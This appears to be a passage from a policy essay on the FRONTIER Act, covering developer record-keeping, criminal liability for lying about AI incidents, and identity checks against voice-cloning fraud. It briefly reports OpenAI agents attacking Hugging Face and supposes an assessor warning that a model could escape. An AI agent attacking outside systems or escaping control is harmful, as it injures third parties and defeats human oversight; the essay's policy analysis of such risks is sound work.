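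In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent checks and records made as events happen. The bill requires very large developers to keep each assessment and its supporting material for at least five years. This material may not include every log of what an agent did, and METR needed such logs to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

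The records would help prosecutors in two ways. A company that knowingly lied to the under secretary about an incident could face charges under the general federal false statements law, which carries up to five years in prison. And if an assessor had warned managers that a model could escape, the managers could not easily claim later that they had not known. In a manslaughter case, that warning might be the best evidence of recklessness, though it would not prove the intent that a hacking charge requires.

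These records would do much less to catch the man who cheats a grandmother, because the bill concerns catastrophes and the voice-cloning company he uses is probably too small to be covered. A rule requiring identity checks similar to those in banking would help more. ControlAI would require large data centres to make such checks, but most fraudsters rent a finished service rather than the computers behind it. Checking every chatbot user would intrude heavily on privacy. Checks would be easier to justify for the few services that offer advanced hacking or biology tools, because they have fewer customers and more of those customers have an employer who can vouch for them.
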